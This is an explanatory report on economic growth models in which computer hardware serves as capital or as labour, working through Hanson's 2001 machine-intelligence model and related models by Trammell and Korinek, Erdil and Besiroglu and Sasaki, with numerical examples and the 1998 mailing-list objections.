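# Computer hardware as capital and labour in growth models of machine intelligence

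## Growth models and the terms they use

Growth models are small sets of equations that economists use to explain how much an economy produces and why that amount changes over time. Most of them divide the inputs to production into capital, meaning machines, buildings, roads and other things that people can make more of, and labour, meaning the work people do. Computer hardware is hard to place in either group because a processor can help an accountant finish the books faster, do the accountant's work, and help design and make more processors. In growth theory, a processor that helps the accountant usually counts as capital and one that replaces the accountant usually counts as labour, although the same processor may do both.

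Whether hardware is classed as capital or labour matters because standard models let an economy build as much capital as it is willing to pay for, while population alone sets the number of workers. If hardware can do people's work, that difference disappears. In *Economic Growth Given Machine Intelligence* (2001), Robin Hanson models this case, using "machine intelligence" to mean hardware and software that can do work people would otherwise do.

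### Output and what each input earns

Take a small economy with 1,000 people and 1,000 machines that makes a single good. People can consume the good or turn each unit of it into one machine. All figures for this economy, here and below, are made up for illustration.

A production function is a formula that gives output from the quantities of inputs and the level of technology. A very common one, the Cobb-Douglas function, raises each input to a power and multiplies the results:

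Y = A × K^β × H^α

Y is output per year, K is the number of machines, H is human labour, and A is general technology, which covers anything that lets the same inputs produce more. If A = 1, β = 1/3 and α = 2/3, then 1,000 machines and 1,000 people produce 10 × 100 = 1,000 units a year.

The marginal product of an input is the extra output from one more unit of it, with everything else unchanged. One more machine adds about a third of a unit a year to this economy, and one more person adds about two-thirds. Competition pushes pay towards these amounts. Trammell and Korinek (2020) explain in *Economic Growth under Transformative AI* that if one firm pays an input less than it adds to output, another firm will offer more. So each worker earns 0.67 units and the owner of each machine collects 0.33. In total, workers receive 667 units and owners receive 333, which adds up to the economy's whole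 output of 1,000.

In a Cobb-Douglas economy, the income shares of labour and capital equal their exponents, here two-thirds and one-third, however many machines there are. This is part of the form's appeal, since Trammell and Korinek say that capital's share in developed countries is about a third and has been roughly constant over time.

Returns to scale describe how output changes when all inputs grow by the same proportion. With 2,000 people and 2,000 machines, the small economy produces 2,000 units, so it has constant returns. Trammell and Korinek defend this assumption by imagining a second earth with the same labour and capital, which would presumably double output. Robert Solow, in *A Contribution to the Theory of Economic Growth* (1956), pointed out that constant returns amount to assuming that no resource is fixed in supply, as land is. If the exponents were 0.3 and 0.6 instead,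 doubling people and machines would multiply output by only 1.87, so returns would be decreasing. Hanson assumed decreasing returns, partly to keep growth in his model from accelerating without end.

### Why more machines alone stop helping

Capital accumulates when people save part of the output and turn it into machines, and it shrinks as machines wear out. If s is the fraction of output saved and d the fraction of machines that wears out each year (depreciation), then

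change in K per year = s × Y − d × K

Suppose people save 20% of output and 5% of machines wear out. In the first year they build 200 machines and lose 50, which leaves 1,150. Capital has grown by 15%, but output has grown by only 4.8%, because there are still just 1,000 people to work with the machines. The gap persists as the economy gets richer:

| Machines (K) | Output per year (Y) | Output from one more machine | Wage | Net new machines that year |
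|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1,000 | 0.33 | 0.67 | 150 |
| 3,375 | 1,500 | 0.15 | 1.00 | 131 |
| 8,000 | 2,000 | 0.08 | 1.33 | 0 |

Doubling output takes eight times as many machines. These diminishing returns to capital eventually stop growth, because saving rises in proportion to output while wear rises in proportion to the number of machines. At 8,000 machines, the two are equal at 400 a year. If people saved 40% instead, the economy would still stop growing, but at a higher level of about 22,600 machines and 2,800 units of output.

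Solow showed that with production of this kind and a growing workforce, capital and output eventually grow at the same rate as the workforce, so output per person levels off unless technology improves. His equation has no separate term for depreciation because he measured output after subtracting what was needed to replace worn-out capital. Hanson ignored depreciation.

### When the workforce is also a product

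Now suppose somebody invents a machine worker: a computer or robot that does exactly what one person does, costs one unit of output like any other machine, and wears out at the same rate. Write U for the number of machine workers. The production function becomes

Y = A × K^β × (H + U)^α

In the economy that has settled at 8,000 machines, a unit of output spent on another ordinary machine yields 0.08 units a year, while the same unit spent on a machine worker yields 1.33. Investors therefore buy machine workers until both investments yield the same return. In this economy, that happens when there are two workers, human or machine, for every ordinary machine.

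From then on investors buy machines and machine workers in fixed proportion. Growth no longer slows because ever more machines have to share the same thousand people. Production has constant returns to scale, so doubling the machines and the workers together doubles output, and each unit of output invested in the mix adds about 0.53 units a year however large the economy becomes. People save a fifth of that (0.106) and wear removes 0.05, so in the long run the economy grows by about 5.6% a year with no improvement in technology. Without machine workers, long-run growth was zero. The wage falls from 1.33 to 0.53 and stays there, since a person now earns what a machine worker earns.

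All this depends on what a machine worker costs. At first, with one ordinary machine per person, an investor would pay at most 2 units for a machine worker, because two ordinary machines would add as much output. With eight ordinary machines per person, the limit is 16 units. As ordinary capital accumulates, labour becomes scarce and expensive, so anything that can replace it becomes more valuable. *Economic Growth under Transformative AI* (Trammell and Korinek, 2023), a later edition of their review, concludes that if it is possible at any cost to build machines that do all work, rising wages will eventually make them profitable. This argument requires wages to keep rising. In the small economy with fixed technology, wages stop rising at 1.33, and no one would ever buy a machine worker priced at 20 units.

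Machines can also free growth from the size of the population without replacing people. *Growth Effects of Additive and Multiplicative Robots alongside Conventional Machines* (Hoon, 2019) compares "additive" robots, which are machine workers in the sense above, with "multiplicative" robots, which make each person's labour more productive in proportion to the number of robots. In Hoon's model, both can start lasting growth in an economy that had none. Additive robots lower the wage at once and it never recovers, while multiplicative robots may lower or raise it at first but then make it keep rising. Hanson's tool computers have a weaker effect than Hoon's multiplicative robots because Hanson gives them diminishing returns of their own.

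The elasticity of substitution, written σ, measures how readily one input can replace another. If an input becomes 1% cheaper relative to another, and buyers respond by using σ% more of it relative to the other, the elasticity is σ. It is zero for left and right shoes, since nobody buys extra left shoes because they are cheap. It is infinite for two inputs that do exactly the same job, since buyers take only the cheaper one. Writing H + U in the formula treats people and machine workers as inputs of this second kind.

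The Cobb-Douglas function sets σ, the elasticity of substitution between ordinary machines and labour, at exactly 1. If σ is below 1, the scarce input limits output and takes a growing share of income as the other input accumulates. If it is above 1, growth in the abundant input alone can sustain growth in output. Trammell and Korinek cite estimates for capital and labour well below 1, so the small economy probably overstates what ordinary machines can do. With σ below 1 and fixed technology, there would be a limit to what 1,000 people could produce, however many machines they had.

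### Doubling times and the sources of technology

The time a quantity takes to double is 0.69 (the natural logarithm of 2) divided by its growth rate. Hanson gives growth rates for world output of 4.3% a year without machine intelligence and 45% with it, so output would double in about 16 years and 18 months respectively. These are continuous rates, meaning that growth compounds at every instant, so a rate of 45% produces a gain of 57% over a year. If output instead rose by 45% from one year to the next, it would take 22 months to double. The distinction hardly matters at 4%. The same formula applies to falling prices, so hardware whose price halves every two years is getting cheaper at a continuous rate of about 35% a year.

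So far A has been constant. In a model with exogenous technology, the modeller sets a path for A, say growth of 1% a year, and nothing in the model can change it. In the small economy without machine workers, this raises output by 1% a year directly, and the extra saving pays for more machines, which raise output further. In the long run capital grows at the same rate as output, so their growth rate g satisfies g = 1% + g/3, which gives g = 1.5%.

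Trammell and Korinek use the same reasoning for an economy in which machines can do all the work but production still needs land. They give land a 5% share of income, so automation raises capital's share from 33% to 95%. The equation becomes g = 1% + 0.95g, and the same 1% of technological progress now produces growth of 20% a year. The 1% is illustrative; they say only that growth rises by more than an order of magnitude. Without land, the equation has no solution because the growth rate keeps rising for as long as technology improves, which economists call superexponential growth.

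Technology is endogenous when its growth depends on other variables in the model. The simplest version is learning by doing, in which the level of technology, A, rises with the total output the economy has ever produced. If A is proportional to that total raised to the power 0.2, each doubling of the total raises A by about 15%. Another version has a research sector. In the equation that Trammell and Korinek use, technology grows faster when there are more researchers and slower the further it has advanced, because new ideas get harder to find.

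If hardware can do research, such as helping to design processors, more output funds more research, which improves technology and raises output again. Whether this loop speeds up or slows down depends on how quickly ideas get harder to find. Making processors, as opposed to designing them, is ordinary capital accumulation. The price of hardware, P, is the number of units of output an economy gives up for one unit of hardware. Hanson tried learning by doing as a variation but mostly kept technology exogenous, because he wanted conservative estimates and endogenous growth gives far more dramatic ones.

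### Origins

In *On The Principles of Political Economy and Taxation*, David Ricardo withdrew his earlier view that labour-saving machinery benefits every class, and argued that it often injures labourers. He did so in a chapter added to the third edition (1821), as Freni and Salvadori (2019) note in *Ricardo on machinery*. He still held that machinery "cannot be made but with the contribution of their labour". Boianovsky and Hoover, in *The Neoclassical Growth Model and Twentieth-Century Economics*, attribute the rise of growth as a major field of economics largely to Solow's articles of 1956 and 1957. The 1956 model has a limit much like Ricardo's, which Solow stated in a footnote: "Here capital cannot be used to produce labor." In a 1988 paper, Paul Samuelson imagined a robot that does one man's work, but Hoon notes that he put it in a classical model of Ricardo's kind. Hanson announced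 the first version of his own analysis, *Economic Growth Assuming Machine Intelligence*, on 30 September 1998. The 2001 revision starts from Solow's framework, adds computers as a separate kind of capital, and replaces human labour H with H + U.

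## Hanson's model: computers as tools and as workers

Hanson's simplest model describes a whole economy with two equations. The first is a Cobb-Douglas production function in which computers are an input of their own:

Y = A × L^α × K^β × M^γ, where L = H + U

M is the stock of computers that people use as tools. K is all other capital, in which Hanson includes education and training. L is labour, which people (H) and machine workers (U) supply together. The second equation says where output goes:

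Y = C + K' + P × (M' + U')

C is consumption, and a prime marks how much a stock grows per year, so K' is the year's new ordinary capital. A unit of ordinary capital costs one unit of output. A unit of hardware costs P, whether its owner uses it as a tool or as a worker. One unit of hardware can do one person's work.

The same machine can therefore enter production in two places. As part of M, it raises wages by making each additional worker more valuable. As part of U, it does the work of a new employee and, all else equal, lowers wages. Hanson included both effects because computers had so far mostly raised the demand for skilled labour, which a model with replacement alone would have contradicted.

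Hanson separates hardware from other capital only because its price has long fallen much faster than other prices. Software is part of M if its price falls like that of hardware, and part of K otherwise.

### What hardware must earn

Investors hold an asset only if it pays as well as the alternatives. Ordinary capital always costs one unit of output, so it only has to earn the interest rate, I. Hardware has to earn more because it loses value while its owner holds it.

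Write g with a subscript for a continuous growth rate, so that g_P is the growth rate of the hardware price and is negative when hardware gets cheaper. Someone who buys one unit of hardware and holds it for a year gains the extra output it produces. The costs are the interest on the purchase price, I × P, and the fall in the hardware's value, −g_P × P. Investors keep buying until the gain only just covers the costs:

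marginal product of hardware = (I − g_P) × P

Hanson writes the right-hand side as (I − ln'P)P. He derives it by imagining that the economy builds one more computer now and one fewer a little later, so the argument does not depend on a market in used machines.

Suppose the interest rate is 6% and the hardware price halves every two years, so g_P is −34.7%. Hardware that costs 100 must then earn about 41 a year, while a building that costs 100 must earn 6. (These figures, like others marked "own calculation", apply Hanson's formulas to numbers he did not work out himself.) A firm that waits a year can buy the same hardware for 71, so it buys now only if a year's use is worth more than it would save by waiting. Falling prices therefore hold back purchases even as they make computers more affordable.

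The marginal product of tool computers is γY/M. Hanson's paper has αY/M, which must be a misprint, since his later equations follow only with γ.

### When machine workers appear

A machine worker costs the same P as a tool computer and must earn the same return. What it earns is the wage. Nobody builds machine workers as long as

wage < (I − g_P) × P

In this period U is zero and every computer is a tool. The first few are very productive, so they are worth buying even when hardware is expensive. Each further one adds less, until another would earn no more than another worker. Before machine workers exist, the wage is αY/H and another tool computer earns γY/M, so the two are equal when M/H = γ/α. With the exponents in Hanson's example, 0.25 for labour and 0.02 for tool computers, firms start building machine workers when the economy has eight units of tool hardware for every 100 people at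 work (own calculation).

The economy reaches this point because wages rise while hardware gets cheaper. In Hanson's example, wages rise by 2.8% a year and the hardware price falls by 34.7%, so the cost of a machine worker falls by 37.5% a year relative to the wage. If a machine worker costs ten times the wage today, its cost will match the wage in about six years (own calculation). Hanson's model does not include a date when machine intelligence is invented, so firms start using it when it becomes cheap enough, without needing a breakthrough at that time.

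From then on, both uses of hardware must pay equally well, which requires 12.5 workers, human or machine, for each unit of tool hardware. Once machine workers greatly outnumber people, about 93% of all hardware serves as labour (own calculation), up from zero before the switch. Hanson considered such a sudden change unrealistic, and his next model lets computers take over one type of job after another.

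### The growth formula

In a Cobb-Douglas function, the growth rate of output is the growth rate of technology plus the growth rates of the inputs, each multiplied by its exponent:

g_Y = g_A + α × g_L + β × g_K + γ × g_M

The investors' conditions determine how fast capital grows. Ordinary capital must earn a constant interest rate, so βY/K is constant and K grows as fast as output. The return on tool computers must fall at the same rate as their price, so M grows at g_Y − g_P. Spending on hardware therefore grows as fast as output, and the quantity of hardware grows faster because its price is falling.

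Labour is what changes when machine workers arrive. Until then it grows with the population, at g_H. Afterwards the economy adds workers by buying hardware, so labour grows at g_Y − g_P, as tool computers do. Putting these rates into the equation and solving for g_Y gives two formulas:

Without machine workers: g_Y = (g_A + α × g_H − γ × g_P) / (1 − β − γ)

With machine workers: g_Y = (g_A − (α + γ) × g_P) / (1 − α − β − γ)

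The numerator of each fraction adds up the sources of growth from outside the model: better technology, more people and cheaper hardware. The denominator is below 1 because extra output pays for extra capital, so dividing by it magnifies that growth. With machine workers, labour's exponent, α, multiplies the fast fall in hardware prices instead of slow population growth. α also makes the denominator smaller, because the economy can now build labour.

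For his example, Hanson chose values he considered conservative: α = 0.25, β = 0.5, γ = 0.02, population growth of 1.5% a year, technology growth of 1%, and a hardware price that halves every two years.

Without machine workers: (1% + 0.25 × 1.5% + 0.02 × 34.7%) / 0.48 = 2.07% / 0.48 = 4.3%

With machine workers: (1% + 0.27 × 34.7%) / 0.23 = 10.36% / 0.23 = 45%

The numerator becomes five times as large and the denominator shrinks by about half, so growth is ten times as fast. The stock of hardware grows even faster than output, by about 80% a year, so the number of machine workers doubles roughly every ten months (own calculation).

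Hanson expected some readers to dismiss such a growth rate. He pointed to his own projection from the history of world output, which gave a median forecast that the economy would start doubling every one to two years around 2025. That had not happened by then, though he had attached large uncertainty to the forecast.

### How much comes from cheaper hardware

The jump from 4.3% to 45% combines the effects of replacing people and of falling hardware prices, which the formulas can separate. The growth rates for a flat hardware price are this report's own calculations.

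| | Hardware price stays flat | Hardware price halves every two years |
|---|---|---|
| No machine workers | 2.9% | 4.3% |
| Machine workers | 4.3% | 45% |

Cheaper hardware alone adds about 1.4 percentage points to growth and machine workers alone add about 1.5, but together they add 42. This is because a hardware price that falls one point faster raises growth by about 1.2 points when hardware also supplies the labour, compared with 0.04 points when computers are only tools, which have an exponent of just 0.02.

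In Hanson's model, if machines can do all the work but hardware never gets cheaper, the economy grows about as fast as the world economy he took as his starting point. If the price of hardware halved every four years instead of every two, growth with machine workers would be 25% (own calculation).

In *Explosive Growth from AI Automation*, Erdil and Besiroglu (2023) summarise Hanson's result as the economy growing about as fast as computing capacity improves, which they give as 40% a year. Hanson's figure is 45%, and growth is close to the rate of hardware improvement because of the exponents he chose. With other exponents, the economy could grow much faster or slower than hardware improves.

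General technology and hardware improve no faster after the switch than before it. In *An overview of models of technological singularity*, Sandberg therefore calls the model a "linear singularity", meaning that machines become more cost-effective than people without technical progress speeding up. Output grows faster because the same fall in hardware prices now affects a much larger part of production.

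### If some jobs stay human

People may want certain services only from other people. Hanson's example is the status of having a real human servant instead of a machine imitation. He supposes that jobs with an exponent of 0.05 stay human and that machines take over the other 0.20:

(1% + 0.05 × 1.5% + 0.22 × 34.7%) / (1 − 0.5 − 0.22) = 31%

The economy then doubles every 27 months instead of every 18. Hanson describes this as slowing growth "somewhat", but growth falls quite quickly as more of labour's exponent stays human. If half of it does, growth is 17.5% a year and output takes four years to double. Erdil and Besiroglu count growth as explosive when output rises more than 30% above its previous peak within a year. By that definition, growth in Hanson's model is explosive only if the exponent on human-only jobs is below about 0.07 (own calculation).

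These figures also depend on the exponent on human-only jobs staying the same however abundant everything else becomes. If people spend a rising share of their income on things only humans can do, growth will slow further.

Hanson also tested whether his results depended on fixing the hours people work. He let people choose their hours by weighing consumption, leisure and the satisfaction of working. They keep their hours steady before machine workers arrive, because wages and output rise together. Long afterwards, hours are steady again at a lower level, because wages are then too small to influence the choice.

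### Wear, delays and interest rates

Hanson assumed that capital never wears out and that new capital is available the moment someone orders it. Neither assumption affects his growth rates much. If hardware wears out at 20% a year, it has to earn (I + 20% − g_P) × P. In the example with 6% interest, that is about 61 a year on hardware that cost 100, instead of 41, so machine workers would arrive about a year later. But the hardware price still falls at the same rate, and the required return falls with it, so the growth formula stays the same. A fixed delay between order and delivery makes the economy smaller at any given date but doesn't change its eventual growth rate (own calculation).

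Erdil and Besiroglu added delays to a similar model, so that investment turns into machine workers gradually over a few years. The delays slightly lowered predicted growth.

A limit on hardware production would be a more serious problem. Hanson's economy can buy any quantity of hardware at the price P. If the stock of hardware doubles every ten months, the factories that make it have to expand about as fast.

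Interest rates also complicate the result. Hanson assumed the interest rate is constant whenever the economy grows steadily. He justified this partly by supposing that investors have logarithmic utility, meaning that a 1% rise in consumption is worth the same to them however rich they are. Such investors require interest equal to the rate at which they discount the future plus the growth rate of their consumption. If they discount the future by 2% a year, the interest rate is about 6% when the economy grows at 4.3% and about 47% when it grows at 45%. The rate is therefore constant before the switch and long after it, but has to rise between the two levels in between.

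This makes the transition slower than the formulas imply. At 6% interest, the stock of ordinary capital is worth about eight years of output, and at 47% it is worth about one. While the stock is worth eight years of output, it could grow by only about 13% a year even if people invested all output in it. The economy therefore approaches Hanson's 45% rate over a number of years, rather than reaching it with the first machine worker.

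On the fast path, these investors would put about 74% of output into new capital, compared with 36% before. This high figure fits an argument Hanson had made a few months earlier in *Is a singularity just around the corner?* (1998), which describes a slow mode of growth, where people's impatience limits the rate of return, and a fast mode, where the world's total wealth limits investment. The growth formula does not require people to save this much, however. If they invested only 20% of output, growth would approach the same 45%, but capital would be so scarce that the interest rate would be around 200% (own calculation).

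### Objections in 1998

In October 1998, subscribers to the Extropians mailing list, a forum for people interested in radical future technologies, discussed the first version of the paper in a thread called *Re: Economic Growth Assuming Machine Intelligence*. Several questioned its social assumptions more than its equations.

Joe Jenkins asked why Hanson had assumed that intelligent machines would be slaves. Hanson replied that he had not, and that slavery would not affect his results. The reason, given in the 2001 paper, is that investors who pay for a machine worker must recover their money from its earnings, whether they own the machine or lend to an independent machine that repays its debt.

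Jenkins also doubted that the number of machine workers could grow as fast as demand for them, because intelligent beings might object to seeing thousands of copies of themselves, and society might object too. Hanson agreed that governments might intervene, but he thought the first step was to work out what would happen if they did not. That is reasonable, but the answer depends heavily on the assumption that governments do not intervene. If a law capped the number of machine workers, labour would again grow slowly and the formula without machine workers would apply.

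Michael Lorrey (1998) objected to the conclusion about wages. He argued that if half the workforce were machines that earned nothing and the other half were people who earned $30,000, the average wage would fall to $15,000 but no person's wage would have fallen. Hanson answered that he had not predicted poverty for all, and that his results were compatible with humans getting all the consumption. Lorrey's example also leaves out competition between machines and people. An employer who rents a machine pays its owner, even if the machine keeps none of the money, and will not pay a person more for the same work. In Hanson's model human wages do fall, and people can become richer only through what they own.

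Eliezer Yudkowsky (1998) thought that growth this fast would shatter national economies and probably end in wars that killed a significant fraction of mankind. He cited Gubrud's argument that fully automated military production would make rivals want to strike first. Hanson doubted that faster technical change had made wars worse in the past. He added that, even if Gubrud was right, a prediction of war did not contradict predictions about growth, wages and population. The equations do not rule out war, but they leave out the destruction of capital, so the 45% growth rate applies to a world at peace.

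Doug Bailey (1998), whom Hanson thanks in the 2001 paper, expected machine intelligence to make all capital more productive, for example by replacing managers with software that constantly reassigned a company's factories and money to their best uses. Hanson replied that a fall in the price of computation already covered this. He had also told Bailey that greater efficiency would change growth rates only if efficiency kept improving faster than before.

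The formula supports Hanson's second point. A one-off improvement that raised A by 10% would eventually raise output by about 50%, because it would lead to more investment in capital. But an economy growing at 45% a year gains that much in 11 months. If machine managers made A grow by 2% a year instead of 1%, economic growth would rise from 45% to 49% a year (own calculation).

### Why the exponents add up to less than 1

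The exponents in Hanson's model add up to 0.77, so doubling people, computers and other capital raises output by only 71%. Bailey suggested dropping these diminishing returns and letting technology respond to growth inside the model. Hanson replied that models of this type gave a wider range of growth rates and that economists agreed less about how to build them. He had avoided them so that nobody could accuse him of having "cooked" the speed-up.

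The exponents add up to 0.23 less than one, which has the same effect as including a fixed factor with a large share of income. Trammell and Korinek, whose calculation with land follows Hanson's approach, cite evidence that natural resources receive less than 5% of income and that this share is not rising appreciably. That would justify exponents adding up to 0.95 or more.

Hanson tried a change in this direction by raising all three exponents by 20%, which brings their sum to 0.92. He also reduced the growth of general technology so that growth without machine workers stayed the same. (His paper gives that rate as 4.4% here, but as 4.3% just before.) With machine workers, output then doubled in less than six months. The next table changes labour's exponent and keeps his other values. Except for the first row, its figures are this report's own calculations.

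| Sum of exponents | Growth without machine workers | Growth with machine workers | Doubling time with machine workers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.77 | 4.3% | 45% | 18 months |
| 0.90 | 4.7% | 149% | 6 months |
| 0.95 | 4.9% | 332% | 2.5 months |
| 0.99 | 5.0% | 1,800% | 2 weeks |
| 1.00 | 5.0% | no steady rate | none |

The second column barely changes from row to row, so the growth rate of an economy without machine workers is very little evidence of which row is right. The lower rows are not believable as forecasts, because an economy cannot double its factories in two weeks. The assumption of instant production would fail long before growth became that fast.

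In the last row, the formula breaks down. Multiplying both sides of it by 1 − α − β − γ gives

(1 − α − β − γ) × g_Y = g_A − (α + γ) × g_P

When the exponents add up to 1, the left side is zero at any growth rate, while the right side is positive as long as technology improves or hardware gets cheaper. No constant growth rate can satisfy the equation, so growth is superexponential.

In Hanson's model, diminishing returns keep growth from accelerating without limit only because technology improves at a pace set outside the model. Erdil and Besiroglu consider an economy in which machines also do the research. Using an estimate of how quickly new ideas get harder to find, they calculate that growth accelerates without limit if the exponents on everything the economy can build add up to more than 0.68, as Hanson's do, at 0.77.

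If technology and hardware prices are both constant, the right side of the equation is zero as well, and any growth rate satisfies it. How fast the economy grows then depends on how much people save and what a machine worker costs. Erdil and Besiroglu work out this case with an exponent of 0.7 for labour and 0.3 for capital, and they include depreciation. Output grows by more than 30% a year if

cost of a machine worker ≤ $150,000 × s^(10/7)

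where s is the fraction of output saved. They put the cost at about $15,000. This figure comes from the price of machine-learning hardware when they wrote and an estimate that the human brain performs 10^15 operations per second, and it assumes software as efficient as the brain. At that cost, saving 20% of output is enough. With constant returns, then, growth can be explosive even if hardware never gets any cheaper, whereas Hanson's own exponents and a flat price give 4.3%.

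Another subscriber, J. Maxwell Legg, thought the lack of agreement about endogenous growth was a reason to try more such models. Hanson answered that he wanted something closer to a lower bound on growth than to the most realistic model, and that simple models were easier to compare. His choices about returns to scale and technology keep the estimate low, but he also assumed that machines can do every job and that hardware prices keep halving every two years, which raises it, so 45% is not strictly a lower bound. He told Bailey it would be interesting to try the AK model, which he believed was the simplest endogenous model and in which output is proportional to the capital stock.

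## Simpler models: one stock of machines that works and builds machines

The AK model that Hanson mentioned to Bailey reduces production to one input, a stock of machines. In the 2025 revision of their review, Trammell and Korinek begin with a version that still has people in it:

Y = A × K + B × H

K is now a single stock of machines that can do any job, including building more machines. People and machines work separately, and total output is the sum of what they produce. Each person produces B units a year. A has a narrower meaning than in Hanson's model. Making a machine takes one unit of output, so A is the number of machines that one machine can build in a year. Without the human term, the production function is Y = A × K, which gives the AK model its name.

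In a Cobb-Douglas economy each extra machine adds less than the one before. Here it always adds A. With saving rate s and wear d as before, the stock of machines grows at the rate

g_K = s × A − d + s × B × H / K

The last term, which is what people contribute to new machines, shrinks as machines multiply, and growth settles at s × A − d. With A = 0.5, 20% saving and 5% wear, the economy grows by 5% a year indefinitely, with no improvement in technology. The small economy with machine workers ended up in the same state, with A and B both equal to 0.53, so it grew by 5.6%.

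If A rises, the growth rate rises too. Suppose A starts at 0.5 and improves by 2% a year. The stock of machines grows by 5% a year at first, by 15% after 35 years, when A has reached 1, and by 35% after another 35 years (own calculation). Steady technical progress, which gives a Solow economy steady growth, therefore makes growth superexponential here. Trammell and Korinek also expect developers to work on raising A. Once labour no longer limits output, improving machines is worth more than making people more productive, so if both cost the same to develop, it is usually best to improve only the machines.

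Could people stop the acceleration by saving less as they get richer? An investor in this economy earns interest of A − d. If future consumption counts for less at a discount rate δ, and η measures how quickly extra consumption loses its value as people get richer, investors choose a path on which

growth of consumption = (A − d − δ) / η

As long as η is constant, a rising A makes consumption grow ever faster, which requires people to keep investing. The only exception Trammell and Korinek find is if η rises without limit, and quickly enough, as people get richer. Hanson's investors have η = 1. With A = 0.5 and a discount rate of 2% a year, they would eventually save 96% of output, and the economy would grow by 43% a year instead of 5% (own calculation). The difference in growth comes entirely from saving behaviour, though saving on that scale is hard to imagine.

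### People who use tools

Trammell and Korinek show that the additive function, which seems to describe people working with their bare hands, also fits an economy with two sectors, one run by robots alone and one where people work with equipment. In the robot sector, each machine produces A. In the human sector, production is Cobb-Douglas, so equipment has diminishing returns, and owners stop adding it when one more unit would earn less than A. After that, equipment per person stays constant and every new machine goes to the robot sector. Total output is then A for each machine plus a fixed amount for each person.

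If a robot-sector machine produces 0.1 units a year in the earlier economy of 1,000 people, owners equip people until there are about 6,100 machines. Beyond that point, Y = 0.1 × K + 1,217 (own calculation).

A model can include people and land and still produce endless growth. *A Convex Model of Equilibrium Growth* (1990) includes fixed factors and follows Solow, except that the marginal product of capital does not fall to zero however large the inputs become. For growth to continue, the saved part of the return on capital must also cover wear. In the economy just described it does not, because saving 20% of a return of 0.1 gives 0.02, which is less than the wear of 0.05.

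### Splitting one stock between equipment and robots

Trammell and Korinek's next model is closer to Hanson's, which inspired it. Owners have one stock of capital and use a fraction z of it as equipment and the rest as robots. A unit of capital makes θ robots, each of which does one person's work:

Y = A × (z × K)^β × (H + θ × (1 − z) × K)^(1−β)

A again stands for general technology. A robot costs 1/θ units of output, so 1/θ corresponds to Hanson's hardware price P, except that it stays constant.

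A unit of capital adds βY/(zK) to output as equipment. Used as robots, it supplies θ workers, each of whom adds (1 − β)Y divided by the total number of workers. Before there are any robots, z is 1 and the number of workers is H. Robots are then worth building once θ(1 − β)Y/H exceeds βY/K, which means

K/H > β / ((1 − β) × θ)

Past that point owners keep the two returns equal. A little algebra then gives equipment as β × (K + H/θ) and the total workforce, human and robot, as (1 − β) × (H + θK). Putting both into the production function gives

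Y = A × β^β × (1 − β)^(1−β) × (θ^(1−β) × K + θ^(−β) × H)

This is the additive function again, with different constants. Output is proportional to K + H/θ, so each person adds as much output as the capital that would buy a robot. Capital no longer has diminishing returns because equipment and workers now increase together.

Output would still become proportional to capital even if owners always put half of the capital into each use. With β = 1/3, the economy would eventually produce only about 6% less per unit of capital than with the best split (own calculation).

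### A robot that costs $100,000

The following example and its calculations are this report's own, not Trammell and Korinek's. Suppose β is 1/3 and a robot costs $100,000. Robots become worth buying once there is $50,000 of capital per worker. If capital is then worth three years of output, a worker produces about $16,700 a year, and one more dollar of capital adds 11 cents a year. From then on, this return no longer falls. But people save only a quarter of output, or about 3 of those 11 cents, while 5 cents of every dollar of capital wears out each year. If investment came only from the output the machines add, the stock of machines would shrink by 2.2% a year.

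The table shows what happens at other robot prices if general technology stays as it was.

| Price of a robot | Capital per worker at which robots pay | Yearly output per dollar of capital in the long run | Long-run growth rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| $100,000 | $50,000 | $0.11 | −2.2% |
| $41,400 | $20,700 | $0.20 | 0% |
| $10,000 | $5,000 | $0.52 | 8% |
| $1,000 | $500 | $2.39 | 55% |

The function is linear in every row, so linearity alone does not produce fast growth. It removes the limit that diminishing returns put on output, but the growth rate then depends on what a robot costs and how much people save.

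Despite the negative rate in the first row, the economy settles at a steady level, because people save too and their savings replace part of the wear. At that level there is $125,000 of capital per worker, one robot for every two people, and output of $25,000 per worker. Without robots, output would have settled at about $21,500 per worker.

*Growth with Automation Capital and Declining Population* (Sasaki 2022, published in *Economics Letters* in 2023) works out this outcome in general. In its model, robots replace workers one for one and cost the same as a unit of ordinary capital. Let n be population growth and R the fixed return on capital once robots are profitable. If the saving rate is above (d + n)/R, output per head grows forever. If it is between β(d + n)/R and (d + n)/R, owners build robots, but capital per head levels off and output per head stops growing. If it is lower still,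 nobody builds robots.

Sasaki then applies the model to Japan, with a population that falls by 0.19% a year, 7% depreciation, a capital exponent of 0.3 and household saving of 10%. Japan ends up with robots but no growth per head. With saving of 15% it would grow by 1.3% a year, and the threshold for growth is saving of 12.5%. These assumptions favour robots, because in his units robots become profitable when capital is worth only about half a year of output (own calculation). Each unit of capital is therefore far more productive than in the example with the $100,000 robot.

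He also finds that if the population falls faster than machines wear out, output per head grows no matter how much people save. For Japan, the population would have to fall by more than 7% a year. Even then, if people saved nothing, total output would fall while output per head rose.

### How growth speeds up after the switch

The example with the $100,000 robot held technology fixed, whereas Trammell and Korinek let it improve. In that example, a saving rate of 25% and capital worth three years of output imply that capital was growing by 3.3% a year when robots became profitable. With a constant population, steady growth at that rate requires A to rise by 2.2% a year. If A keeps rising at that rate and robots still cost $100,000, output growth is still 3.3% when robots become profitable and then rises gradually, to about 4% after 25 years, 7% after 50 and 23% after a century (own calculation).

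Trammell and Korinek argue that rising wages will eventually make robots profitable and that rapid growth will follow. In this example it does, but the growth rate takes a working lifetime to double. A falling robot price would raise growth much sooner. If the price halved every two years, as Hanson assumed for hardware, it would fall tenfold in under seven years and a hundredfold in just over 13, taking the economy from the first row of the table to the last.

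### When savings come out of wages

A linear economy can also fail to grow for a reason that models with a constant saving rate leave out. In an earlier and longer edition of their review, Trammell and Korinek describe a model by Sachs and Kotlikoff with the same split between equipment and robots, but with two generations. The young work and save half of their wages. The old own the capital, spend everything it earns, and then sell it and spend that money too.

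When robots improve, output rises for one generation. But wages fall, so the young save less and the next generation has less capital. With β = 1/2 and one young person, raising θ from 25 to 100 eventually lowers output by 22%, from 0.225 to 0.175 (own calculation). Better robots thus make the economy poorer in the long run, even though output remains a linear function of capital throughout.

The result depends on nobody reinvesting the income from capital. Trammell and Korinek point to evidence that people who live mainly on wages save less than people who live mainly on capital. If so, a shift of income towards owners of capital would raise growth. The model is still useful because it shows that the saving rate, s, need not be constant.

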